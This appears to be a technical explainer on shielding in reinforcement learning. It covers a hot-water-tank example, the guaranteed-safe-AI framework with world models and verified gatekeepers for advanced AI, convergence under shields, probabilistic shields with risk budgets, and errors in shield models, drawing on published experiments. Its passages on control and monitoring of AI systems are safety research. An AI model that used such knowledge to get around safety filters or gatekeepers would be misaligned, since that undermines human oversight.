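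Suppose the learner has discovered that the heater uses least energy at about 50 litres, keeps the tank close to that level, and never proposes an unsafe action. The shield never blocks anything, so removing it would not have changed any run so far. The learner is keeping the tank safe in practice, but the proof still contains no premise about the learner. A user who wants the guarantee must therefore still check the abstraction. To remove the shield safely, the user would have to show that the learner will never propose an unsafe action, even in situations it has not yet met, which is the task shielding is meant to make unnecessary.

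If the same cautious learner controls the tank with the faster inflow, the tank may run for years without an overflow, even though the abstraction is false and there is no guarantee. That record is weak evidence for the abstraction, because the tank has never been near the limits where the error matters. If the learner is then replaced by an updated one that prefers a fuller tank, the first time it opens the valve at 93 litres can cause an overflow, even with the same shield and plumbing.

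So when a premise is false, the remaining risk can depend heavily on the learner. A destructive policy would reach the faulty limit at the first opportunity, a random one would reach it eventually, and the cautious one might never reach it. But that difference gives a user no guarantee. The proof and the user's checks concern the shield's world model, even if the agent has an excellent one of its own.

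### The general form: guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the same kind of argument for AI systems in general. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. By their definition, the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, overestimate what can happen. They argue that without such a model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but most harms are outcomes in the world.

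The framework does not depend on how developers produced the AI, which may remain a black box. A shield fits this framework, with the abstraction as the world model. The main difference is that a verifier checks a given system or its output, while the safety game is used to construct a component that makes any learner pass the check.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and level 2 is a machine-learned source of causal models that people can test against scientific ones. At level 3, domain experts audit the causal models in full, and at level 4 the model is formally verified to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification holds in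 every possible world. The traffic-light shield of Bloem and colleagues would belong at level 5, since its rules concern only the lamps it sets. The tank's abstraction looks more like level 3, because experts can audit the bound on the inflow but nobody has derived it from physics.

The framework also allows for doubt about the model. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least

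(1 − ε)ⁿ

The tank's shield makes one decision per second, or 86,400 per day. If ε is one in a million, the bound is about 99.6% for an hour and 92% for a day. A proof that is absolute within the model may therefore support only a modest claim about the world, which weakens as the run gets longer. The value of ε also has to come from outside the proof.

### Whether adequate world models can be had

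Critics have focused on the world model. In the 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that the framework only moves the problem, because developers must now show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that neural networks are far too large for formal tools, but this objection doesn't apply to shields, which leave the network unverified.

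Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives more detailed reasons for doubt. Engineers verified the landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, not that the rover would land safely. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software. Dickson also considers a proposal for machines that provably cannot synthesise harmful DNA. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body, with some 36 trillion cells, over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes. Data on the starting conditions would be just as hard to obtain. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would still not know whether the physical machine matched the one described in the proof.

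The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a guarantee needs a sound model, but not an exact one. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane, and to show that none of these interactions lets the virus in. This wouldn't require simulating a whole body. Such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as the water tank's shield forbids some harmless valve settings. The reply weakens Dickson's argument from complexity, since a bound can take far less computation than a simulation, but it doesn't show that the bound is true. That would require establishing that the virus has no other way into cells, which is again a premise about the world.

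Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they are true. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This inference is weaker, because a safety guarantee needs a model that covers every course of events, whereas a plan needs one that is right about only a single course. The AI's model might also be inside a neural network that nobody can audit.

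*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds two practical measures. A runtime monitor can compare observations with the model and hand control to a cautious backup controller when they disagree. A verifier can limit its check to whether the backup could still recover the system over the next few steps, which is similar to checking whether the agent is still in the winning region. The essay also narrows the claim by recommending the approach for fields that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and advising against it for chatbots. *AI and World Models* (2026) goes further and calls for a symbolic world model that includes the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one.

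The largest attempt to put the framework into practice, Safeguarded AI, has since changed course. The programme, funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to place advanced AI behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the programme dropped its plan to train specialised AI and put more effort into mathematical tools. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, with energy, transport and other physical systems to follow as the tools mature.

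Neither document cites the difficulty of world models as the reason. Still, the new starting point is software, where models are unusually good because people wrote the code and can read its exact definition. Ammann expects that as faster AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which humans must then audit.

By late 2026, the two sides disagree mainly about how many parts of the world can be modelled adequately, and less about what a proof establishes. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that a model omits nothing important, and that developers should keep using evidence from deployment to narrow the gap between the model and the world. They allow exceptions for bounded problems. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has a complete specification and a complete list of inputs,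 so a proof can settle whether it adds correctly, though not whether it overheats. The water tank is an intermediate case. An engineer can measure the greatest inflow the pipe allows and build a shield based on it, but the guarantee no longer holds if someone fits a stronger pump.

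## What the learner gains from a shield and what it does not learn

The safety proof does not depend on the learner, but the shield changes what the learner experiences. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the learner's options. A post-shield replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses, so the learner observes the effect of a different action. Designers therefore need to know whether learning still works and what the trained policy would do without the shield.

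### Why learning still converges

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the shield as part of the environment. Each state of the combined system is a pair of an environment state and a shield state. A pre-shield deletes the forbidden actions from each pair, while a post-shield keeps them but gives each one the consequences of its replacement. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write the second case as a "filtered" MDP. If φ(s, a) is the action that reaches the environment when the learner proposes a in state s, then

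P_φ(s, a, s′) = P(s, φ(s, a), s′)

R_φ(s, a) = R(s, φ(s, a))

The environment and the shield together form an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with the shield in place. Learners that use neural networks generally have no convergence guarantee, and a shield does not give them one.

The argument requires a shield that stays the same throughout training, because the transition probabilities of an MDP do not change over time. If a post-shield picks its replacements at random, it must always use the same probabilities in the same situation.

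The learner may also need to see the shield's internal state. Suppose the water tank holds 50 litres and the valve is open. If the valve opened one second ago, the shield will keep it open whatever the learner proposes. If it opened three seconds ago, the shield will let the learner close it. For a learner that observes only the water level, the same proposal at the same level could have different effects, so the process would no longer be Markov. Adding the valve history to the learner's input solves this. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the learner does not need the extra input if the latest observation already determines the shield's state, as it does for a robot that only has to avoid fixed walls.

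Convergence guarantees only the best policy available under the shield in use. Oh and colleagues prove that this is also the best safy policy overall when the shield is "perfect", meaning that it blocks an action only if the action could take the agent out of the real environment's winning region. With such a shield, a policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered MDP is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided it runs through the same filter. A shield built from a loose abstraction is not perfect because it also blocks harmless actions. The learner then converges to a policy that forgoes those actions, even if they would earn more reward.

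Oh and colleagues also trained a simulated car with five random seeds per method. One of their filters simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. With this filter, the car had no safety violations, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of an unfiltered learner. It learned much faster than the unfiltered learner on a task that rewards speed around a circle inside a walled square. The gain was smaller on a task of driving to a goal, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway.

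### The reward for a replaced action

When a post-shield replaces an action, the learner receives the reward for an action it did not propose. It can use that reward to update its estimate for the executed action as usual. For the proposed action, Alshiekh and colleagues consider assigning either a negative reward or the reward that the replacement earned.

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres, the valve has been closed for a while, and every entry in the Q-table is 0. The learner proposes opening the valve, and the shield keeps it closed. The heater's energy use gives a reward of −3. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for "closed" drops to −1.5.

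With a punishment of −10, the entry for "open" drops to −5, so the learner will prefer "closed" next time. It has learned to avoid an unsafe action without causing an overflow. But it learns this only in the states where it proposed the unsafe action, and only if the punishment is large enough. If the heater's cost at 95 litres were 12 instead of 3, repeated updates would leave the punished action with a higher value than the safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

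If the learner credits the proposal instead, the entry for "open" also drops to −1.5. Because both proposals leave the valve closed, both entries now receive the same updates, and an optimal policy may choose either. Either choice is harmless while the shield is on. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that, under both options, the shield has to remain active after training.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* advises tying the reward to the executed action. If the learner updates only that action's entry and not the proposed action's, the entry for "open" at 95 litres stays at 0. Every entry the learner has tested becomes negative because heating always uses energy, so the learner keeps proposing "open" at 95 litres indefinitely. With a pre-shield, the learner never gets to try "open" at that level, so the entry also keeps its initial value. If someone then removes the shield, the untested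 action has the highest entry in the table and becomes the learner's first choice.

### Shielded learners in experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues ran experiments on five tasks. The tank experiment also used SARSA, an algorithm similar to Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the learner takes next.

| Task | Learner | Shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit coloured regions of a 9 × 9 grid in order | Q-table | Post-shield against hitting walls and staying on a bomb for more than two steps | No violations, faster learning |
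| The same kind of task on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Q-table | Post-shield against hitting walls or the opponent | No violations, but the best path in only one variant |
| Drive a car around a block | Q-learning with a neural network | Pre-shield and post-shield against hitting walls | No crashes, faster learning |
| Play *Seaquest* | Q-learning with a neural network, from screen images | Post-shield that makes the submarine surface before its oxygen runs out, and not surface early without divers | No violations, unchanged score |
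| Run the hot water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | Post-shield for the level and valve rules | The same optimal policy, reached much sooner |

The learner learns faster because the shield keeps it out of episodes that end in a crash and because each replaced action can provide several updates at once. A learner that ranks three actions can make up to four updates in one step, one for each rejected action and one for the action executed. On the larger grid, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no punishments found the best path. The others settled on a worse one, so punishing a learner can worsen its performance, and it still needs the shield.

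*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar experiment with two drones on a grid. One drone delivers packages, and a pre-shield restricts its actions using a model that assumes the other drone is trying to hit it. The learner used a version of proximal policy optimisation, a common deep-learning method, that accepts lists of forbidden actions. Averaged over five runs, the shielded learner had no violations and reached a good reward in a fraction of the time. The unshielded learner eventually reached a similar reward, after many collisions. The shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

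Shields can also slow learning. The same article warns that visiting unsafe states may help a learner generalise, and that a restrictive shield can keep the learner from finding the best policy.

### What zero violations show

Pranger and Könighofer include MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents, with their software library. In one world, an opponent patrols a fixed route, but the shield's model allows it to make the worst possible moves. Over five runs, the shielded learner soon reached the goal and kept avoiding capture, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent. In a world with slippery tiles beside lava, two shields that tolerate a small risk allowed only a few falls into the lava. The unshielded learner earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

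In MiniGridSafe, the shield's model matches the simulated world by construction, and the "precise" grid-world abstractions of Alshiekh and colleagues match theirs too. Zero violations here confirm that the winning region is correct and that the program applies it properly. They cannot test the premise that the abstraction allows everything the real environment can do, because the experimenters made that premise true when they set up the simulation. For example, safe episodes with a simulated tank don't show what the inflow of a real tank can be.

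*Seaquest* is a somewhat better test. The experimenters did not write the game, so they presumably had to work out how depth and oxygen change. A real test of the premise needs an environment, built or natural, that is independent of the shield's model. The comparisons of learning speed are more informative than the violation counts because the construction does not guarantee that a shielded learner will be faster.

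### When the learner cannot see the whole state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) studied six grid worlds that hide part of the state. In one, Obstacle, the agent moves through a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. In another, a rover receives noisy readings of its position and fuel.

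Their shield relies on a state estimator, a program that keeps a list of all the states the agent could be in. The estimator updates the list after each action and observation, and it needs to know only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. The shield permits an action only if, whichever list results, the agent can still stay safe and reach its goal. The model must contain exactly the transitions possible in the real environment to guarantee both safety and reaching the goal, but it may contain extra ones if only safety is required.

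Carr and colleagues tested whether the estimator could replace the shield by giving its list of possible positions to unshielded learners as an extra input. This sped up learning in some of the worlds but did not make the learners safe, because the estimator tracks where the agent may be, not where an action could lead. In the maze, one such learner valued moving south at 784 and west at 733, although south was dangerous from some of the positions on the list. It moved south twice and hit a trap.

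Carr and colleagues also gave an unshielded learner the observation, the list of possible states and the shield's list of permitted actions, but let it choose any action. A shielded learner that received only the observation still did far better in the maze. The unshielded learner had all the relevant information but first had to learn what it meant.

The shield did not always help. It made little difference in a pursuit task where unsafe actions rarely led to a collision. In the rover task, it sent the rover back to refuel whenever there was a chance of being stranded. When episodes were very short, the unshielded rover did better by heading for the goal with the fuel it had, at the risk of being stranded.

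Carr and colleagues then switched the shield off after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either suddenly or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0, and the learner continued to train. The table gives the number of violations for the learning method REINFORCE, averaged over the six worlds. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Setting | During training | After training |
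|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

With the gradual method, the learner's rewards were close to those of the permanently shielded learner. The paper's abstract states that agents "remain safe" after initial training with a shield, but the five remaining violations contradict this. The method also gives up safe exploration, since the learner finds out about unsafe actions by occasionally taking them. Twenty-seven crashes may be acceptable for a warehouse robot with rubber bumpers, but not for a passenger aircraft. Carr and colleagues recommend removing the shield mainly where it is too cautious and the harm is tolerable.

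### When the shield can come off

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* claims safety in deployment only with the shield in place. By contrast, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) says engineers may discard the shield once the learner has found an optimal policy, or keep it as a monitor if the policy has no guarantee of its own.

Whether the shield can be discarded safely depends on how the program stores the policy. A table that lists one permitted action for every winning position is safe without the shield, by the same induction that proves the shield correct. A table of Q-values lacks this guarantee, because the program picks the action with the highest value, and the values for blocked actions may never have changed. For the tank, an engineer could check that the policy's choice is on the shield's list in all 585 winning positions. If it is, removing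 the shield would change nothing. But the check uses the shield's list, so the guarantee still depends on the same abstraction. Such a check is much harder for a neural network with continuous inputs.

Recent measurements show that an unchecked policy can fail badly. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robots behind a filter that corrects unsafe actions, then ran them without it. One practical reason to remove the filter is that correcting 20 robots jointly took 16.9 milliseconds per step, about a third of the time available. In the hardest setting, three robots had to cross an arena with four obstacles. Each method ran for 300 episodes.

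Robots trained with soft actor-critic, in which one network proposes actions and another estimates their value, collided in 98.3% of episodes. The filter had turned many different proposals into the same safe action, so the learner credited unsafe proposals with safe results, just as the tank's learner did with "open" at 95 litres. Gadipudi and colleagues also tested a variant that penalizes the learner for approaching obstacles and for triggering the filter. The collision rate fell to 44%, but only about 11% of the robots reached their goals, because every route through a crowded crossing passes close to an obstacle.

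Another method, implicit Q-learning, learned only from the actions that the filter had let through or substituted, and its robots collided in 8% of episodes. They still collided because the filter had kept the robots away from near-collisions during training, so the data contained few examples of how to get out of one. With 16 robots in the arena, robots trained with either implicit Q-learning or plain soft actor-critic collided in every episode.

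To address this, the researchers add a training step before removing the filter. They generate artificial states in which robots are about to collide, use the filter to find the right action in each, and train the policy to imitate those actions. No robot has to enter these states. With this addition, there were no collisions in the three-robot setting, and in 17 of 18 flights with small real drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

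Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound for robots that control their velocity directly. Let ρ be the safety margin around an obstacle and h the robot's distance from the edge of that margin. The filter lets h shrink no faster than αh, for some constant α. Let ν be the amount by which the unfiltered policy exceeds this rate. If the robot starts outside the margin and ν stays below αρ, the robot never hits the obstacle. With α equal to 1 per second and a margin of 10 centimetres, the policy may exceed the permitted speed of approach by almost 10 centimetres per second at every step without a collision.

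Training cannot ensure that ν stays this small everywhere, but it can make the average of ν² small over the sampled states. The probability of being in collision with a given obstacle at any one step is then at most

C · E[ν²] / (αρ)²

where E[ν²] is that average and C limits how much more often the deployed robot visits any region than the training samples did. Unlike a shield's safety proof, this result needs premises about the learner: it must have imitated the filter closely, and it must not stray into situations that the samples hardly covered. With 16 robots instead of 3, the full method led to collisions in 7% of episodes.

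Keeping the filter on avoids these extra premises. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the learner then adopts strategies that rarely trigger it. If a shield is added only at deployment, the system is safe as long as the shield's premises hold, but *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that replacing the policy's actions may lower performance. Oh and colleagues cite earlier cases in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept proposing the same unsafe action, and the machine oscillated between the proposal and the correction.

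## Shields that allow a limited risk

In some systems, no action is safe against everything the environment might do. Suppose the tank's inflow valve sticks open about once in a million openings. The game doesn't account for how rare this is, so the environment can make the valve stick the first time it opens, and the tank overflows. If the agent never opens the valve, the tank may run dry. The winning region is therefore empty, and no shield exists. An engineer could leave the fault out of the abstraction, but the safety proof would then falsely assume that the valve never sticks.

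*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a probabilistic shield as a compromise for handling sensors and actuators, which fail rarely but sometimes with catastrophic results. This shield replaces the game with a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities the designer knows. It permits an action if the computed risk of a violation is below a threshold.

### Computing the lowest achievable risk

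The computation usually covers only a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon h. Without a horizon, rare faults would be certain to happen eventually, so every action would carry a risk of 1 and the shield would again forbid everything. For example, if the tank's valve opens once a minute, the chance that it sticks is about 65% within two years and 100% over unlimited time. Designers can set the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure needs.

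Let m_h(s) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state within h steps from state s, if the agent acts as safely as possible. For a bad state it is always 1. For any other state, m₀(s) is 0, and for h of at least 1

m_h(s) = min_a Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) · m_{h−1}(s′)

The risk of action a is the sum, over all successor states s′, of the probability of reaching s′ times the lowest achievable risk from s′. A program computes these values for one step, then for two, and so on up to the horizon h. Computation time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

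Suppose again that the wind diverts the delivery drone with probability 0.05, and that the drone can get away from cells 3B and 4B without risk. In the game, 4A is simply a dangerous cell, whereas the recursion gives it a risk of 0.05. Flying east from 4A leads into a building whether or not the wind interferes, so its risk is 1. Flying north ends in a building only if the wind interferes, so its risk is 0.05. From 3A, flying east leads to 4A with probability 0.95 and to 4B otherwise, so its risk is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Flying north from 3A carries no risk.

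### The threshold rule and its fallback

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that permits an action if its risk is at most a fixed number ε. With ε at 0.05, the shield lets the drone fly north from 4A, but with ε at 0.03 it blocks both north and east.

An agent can reach such a state even if the model is correct. Suppose an otherwise harmless action elsewhere carries the drone into 4A with probability 0.05. The action's risk is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so a shield with a threshold of 0.03 permits it, and the drone occasionally ends up in 4A, where no action passes. The shield then has to use a fallback, such as choosing the safest action, here north. A probabilistic shield therefore needs a fallback in normal operation, whereas a shield computed from a game needs one only when one of its premises fails.

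An earlier rule avoids the problem by comparing actions. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, permit an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action. With δ at 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has at least one action available. But if the safest action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that carries some risk. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, kept this relative threshold and moved the computation to run time. While a robot drives down a corridor, for example, the program computes the risks of the choices at the next crossing.

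Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*. They used a horizon of ten steps and estimated a model of the ghosts from observed play. The full game had about 10⁵⁰ states, which they reduced to about 10¹² by leaving out the dots that Pac-Man collects. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

| Maze and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
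|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield clearly helped the learner, but it did not keep Pac-Man safe for a whole game. With four ghosts, a ghost caught the shielded Pac-Man in every game before it had eaten all the dots. According to Jansen and colleagues, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop three or four ghosts from encircling Pac-Man.

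*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a gentler test, in which a drone delivers a package among buildings. Each cell has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5% probability of displacing the drone. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Without a shield, the learner chose the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, it had to fly all the way around them, which lowered its final reward. The two shields that allowed some risk led to faster learning and higher rewards than either no shield or the strict one. Lower thresholds also led to fewer collisions, but a threshold of 0.03 does not limit collisions to 3% of flights.

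### How small risks add up

The reason is that the shield applies the threshold afresh at every step. Suppose an agent makes four choices between action A, which is riskless, and action B, which causes a violation with probability 0.08. The designer wants the risk for the whole run to be at most 0.1. After B, the agent could choose A for the rest of the run, so the recursion gives B a risk of 0.08 at every step. A shield with a threshold of 0.1 and no memory therefore permits B all four times. The chance of at least one violation is then

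1 − 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.28

or nearly three times the limit. Over 40 steps it would be 96%.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* asks whether, in a similar case, a shield should permit B at the second step. The shield could permit B because the agent can still behave safely from then on. This is the threshold rule, which allows a total risk of up to 28% in the example. The shield could instead permit B only if the agent has not already taken it, which keeps the total at 8%, or always forbid B, which brings the total to zero.

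The article adopts the threshold rule, while acknowledging that the agent may then take B every time and break the specification. It argues against counting past risks because doing so is hard to compute and penalizes the agent for dangers it has already survived. Always forbidding B works in this example, but in other environments the same caution can block every action even though safe policies exist. Jansen and colleagues had considered such a cautious rule, which assumes the worst possible later choices. In the example, that rule would block even A at the first step, since three uses of B afterwards carry a risk of 22%.

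The designer's limit applies to the risk over the whole run, measured from the start, so an operator who has promised to lose at most one drone in ten cannot keep that promise with the threshold rule. The objection about survived dangers still has some force, because an agent that has survived B once faces the same risk from a second B as it did from the first.

The excess can be much larger than in the example. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield that permits an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest action by no more than a fixed amount. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, an agent trained only for reward had a 47.9% probability of reaching a bad state. This shield didn't change that probability because it never blocked an action. A shield that forbids all avoidable risk reduced the probability to zero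 and permitted 77% of the agent's choices.

### Why the shield must know how the risk is divided

A shield with a memory can do better, but it cannot always have both properties of the classic shield. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with some safe policy.

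The proof uses an environment in which the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a harmless action and one that certainly causes a violation, and the limit on the probability of a violation is 0.5. An agent that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that takes it in both always causes a violation. When an agent in the left room proposes the harmful action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. If the shield permits the action, it must block the harmful action in the right room, which interferes with an agent that would have taken it only there.

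Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that settle such conflicts in advance. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's proposed choices, adding each one only if the worst policy the enlarged shield permits is still within the limit. In the power-management task, the finished shield used the whole 1% of allowed risk and permitted 79% of the choices. The order of the log matters, because an early addition can rule out a more useful later one. They add new choices only between runs, because they show that updating the shield at every step can let unsafe policies through.

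### Risk budgets

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent itself state how it divides the risk. They add a number q to each state, the risk budget, which is the probability of a violation still allowed for the rest of the run. The combined state is (s, q), and the run starts with q equal to the overall limit p. At each step the agent chooses an action a and also a budget q′(s′) for every state s′ that might follow. The shield accepts the choice if it meets two conditions:

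Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) · q′(s′) ≤ q

q′(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

Under the first condition, the average of the next budgets, weighted by their probabilities, may not exceed the current budget. In the second, β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from s′, so the agent cannot assign s′ a budget that is too low to meet. For a bad state β is 1, so the full probability of reaching it counts against the current budget. In the environment with two rooms, an agent can start with a budget of 0.5 and assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse.

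The bound β must not underestimate the risk, or an agent could accept a budget that no action can meet. The usual way to compute β repeats the recursion starting from zero, which gives too low a value if the program stops early. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use algorithms that also approach the true value from above. With their β, every state has an action whose successors' average β is no higher than the state's own. The agent can therefore always continue by taking that action and assigning each successor its β.

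The limit holds for the whole run by induction. From a safe state with budget q, the probability of a violation within zero steps is 0, which is at most q. Suppose for some n the probability of a violation within n steps never exceeds the budget. Then the probability within n + 1 steps is at most the weighted average of the next budgets, which the first condition keeps at or below q. The bound therefore holds for every n, so the total risk from the start is at most p, however long the run. A budget below 1 is possible only if the lowest achievable risk is below 1, so the designer of the tank with the sticking valve would still have to set an end to the run.

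In the example with actions A and B, the run starts with a budget of 0.1. If the agent takes B, it pays 0.08 for the chance of a violation, and the budget q′ for the case in which nothing happens must satisfy

0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × q′ ≤ 0.1

so q′ is at most 0.0217. A second B would need 0.08, so the shield refuses it. If the agent takes A first, it keeps the full 0.1 and can use B later. The agent may also choose at random, and after one B it can spend the remaining budget by taking B again with a probability of 27%. The total risk is then 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.27 × 0.08, or almost exactly 0.1.

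As with the classic shield, the proof doesn't depend on the learner's goal. But under this shield, a learner whose goal is to cause harm can use its whole risk budget, and with a limit of 10% it can cause a violation in one run out of ten. Each training run also has its own budget, so even with a limit of 1%, 10,000 runs may produce about 100 violations without contradicting the guarantee.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if β is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best of all policies within the limit. They tested the method on six tasks with limits between 0.1% and 5%. In one, the agent crosses a 20 × 20 grid with lava and moves in a random wrong direction 4% of the time. The largest task was a version of *Pac-Man* with more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The shielded learner stayed within the limit on every task, during training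 and afterwards. It learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one on most tasks and much more slowly on the lava grids, where it had to find an alternative to the direct route. Two constrained methods tested for comparison earned considerably less reward on all six tasks.

### Simpler budgets

Choosing a budget for every possible successor makes learning harder. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) keep the agent's ordinary actions and give each step t its own risk threshold ε_t. A backup policy, trained only for safety, takes over whenever the agent proposes an action whose risk would exceed ε_t if the backup chose every action after it. They prove that the risk of the whole run stays within the limit if the thresholds add up to no more than that limit and the backup is safe enough at the start.

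Setting the thresholds by dividing the limit evenly is usually too cautious. In the example, each of the four steps would have a threshold of 0.025, so the shield would never permit B, even though one use is within the limit. In practice, Goodall and Belardinelli prefer to keep a running budget. They subtract only the immediate risk of each action, then divide the remainder by the probability of surviving that action. After one B, this leaves (0.1 − 0.08) / 0.92, the same 0.0217 as before.

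In a comparison on four tasks with known probabilities, both methods met the required safety levels to within sampling error. *RECREG* earned more reward on all four, including 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. The more complicated budgets in principle permit better policies, because the agent can save risk for the situations where it is most useful, but a learner may not find those policies in the time available. *ProSh* (2025) uses similar budgets with a learned critic instead of a known model.

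### Correct probabilities as a new premise

The guarantee of a probabilistic shield depends on how likely each transition is, as well as on which transitions are possible. If B actually causes a violation with probability 0.12 instead of 0.08, a shield that forbids all risk would still be correct, because the possible outcomes are the same. The budget shield would permit B once and then again with a probability of 27%, so the total risk would be about 15%, above the 10% limit.

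Erring on the safe side is also harder with a probabilistic model. An engineer can make a worst-case abstraction more cautious by adding transitions, but probabilities must sum to 1, so raising one means lowering another. A model that overestimates how often the wind blows northeast underestimates how often it blows in other directions, and may therefore underestimate the drone's risk near some buildings. The probabilities must also depend only on the state. If the wind comes in gusts, a drone that has just been displaced is more likely to be displaced again, and a model that records only the drone's position will underestimate that risk.

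The required accuracy can be high because errors accumulate over the horizon. When probabilities are estimated, Goodall and Belardinelli's proof requires the error for each action to be at most the step's threshold divided by the number of steps ahead. With the drone demonstration's threshold of 0.03 and 20 steps, the maximum error is 0.0015, so the designer would have to know the 5% probability of wind to within 0.15 percentage points. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) find that shields built on a single estimate of each probability can violate the limit, and they require the budget condition to hold for every probability in a set.

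## When the shield's model or its sensors are wrong

A shield's model can omit something the environment does, or include something it never does. Omissions are dangerous because the shield permits actions whose bad outcomes are missing from the model, as with the tank whose pump delivered 3 litres per second instead of 2. Additions are safe, but they make the shield more restrictive, and if there are too many, no shield can be built.

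In the tank example, a model that is too cautious can leave the shield with no way to guarantee safety. If the inflow is at most u litres per second, the valve may open only at levels up to 99 − 3u, because it has to stay open for three seconds. An engineer who distrusts the figure of 2 and enters 4 lowers the limit from 93 litres to 87, which restricts the learner only slightly. At u = 33 the limit is 0. In the model, opening the valve could then overfill a tank that holds a single litre. Keeping it closed could empty the tank, and keeping it open could overfill it. The winning region is therefore empty, although the real tank is as easy to control as before.

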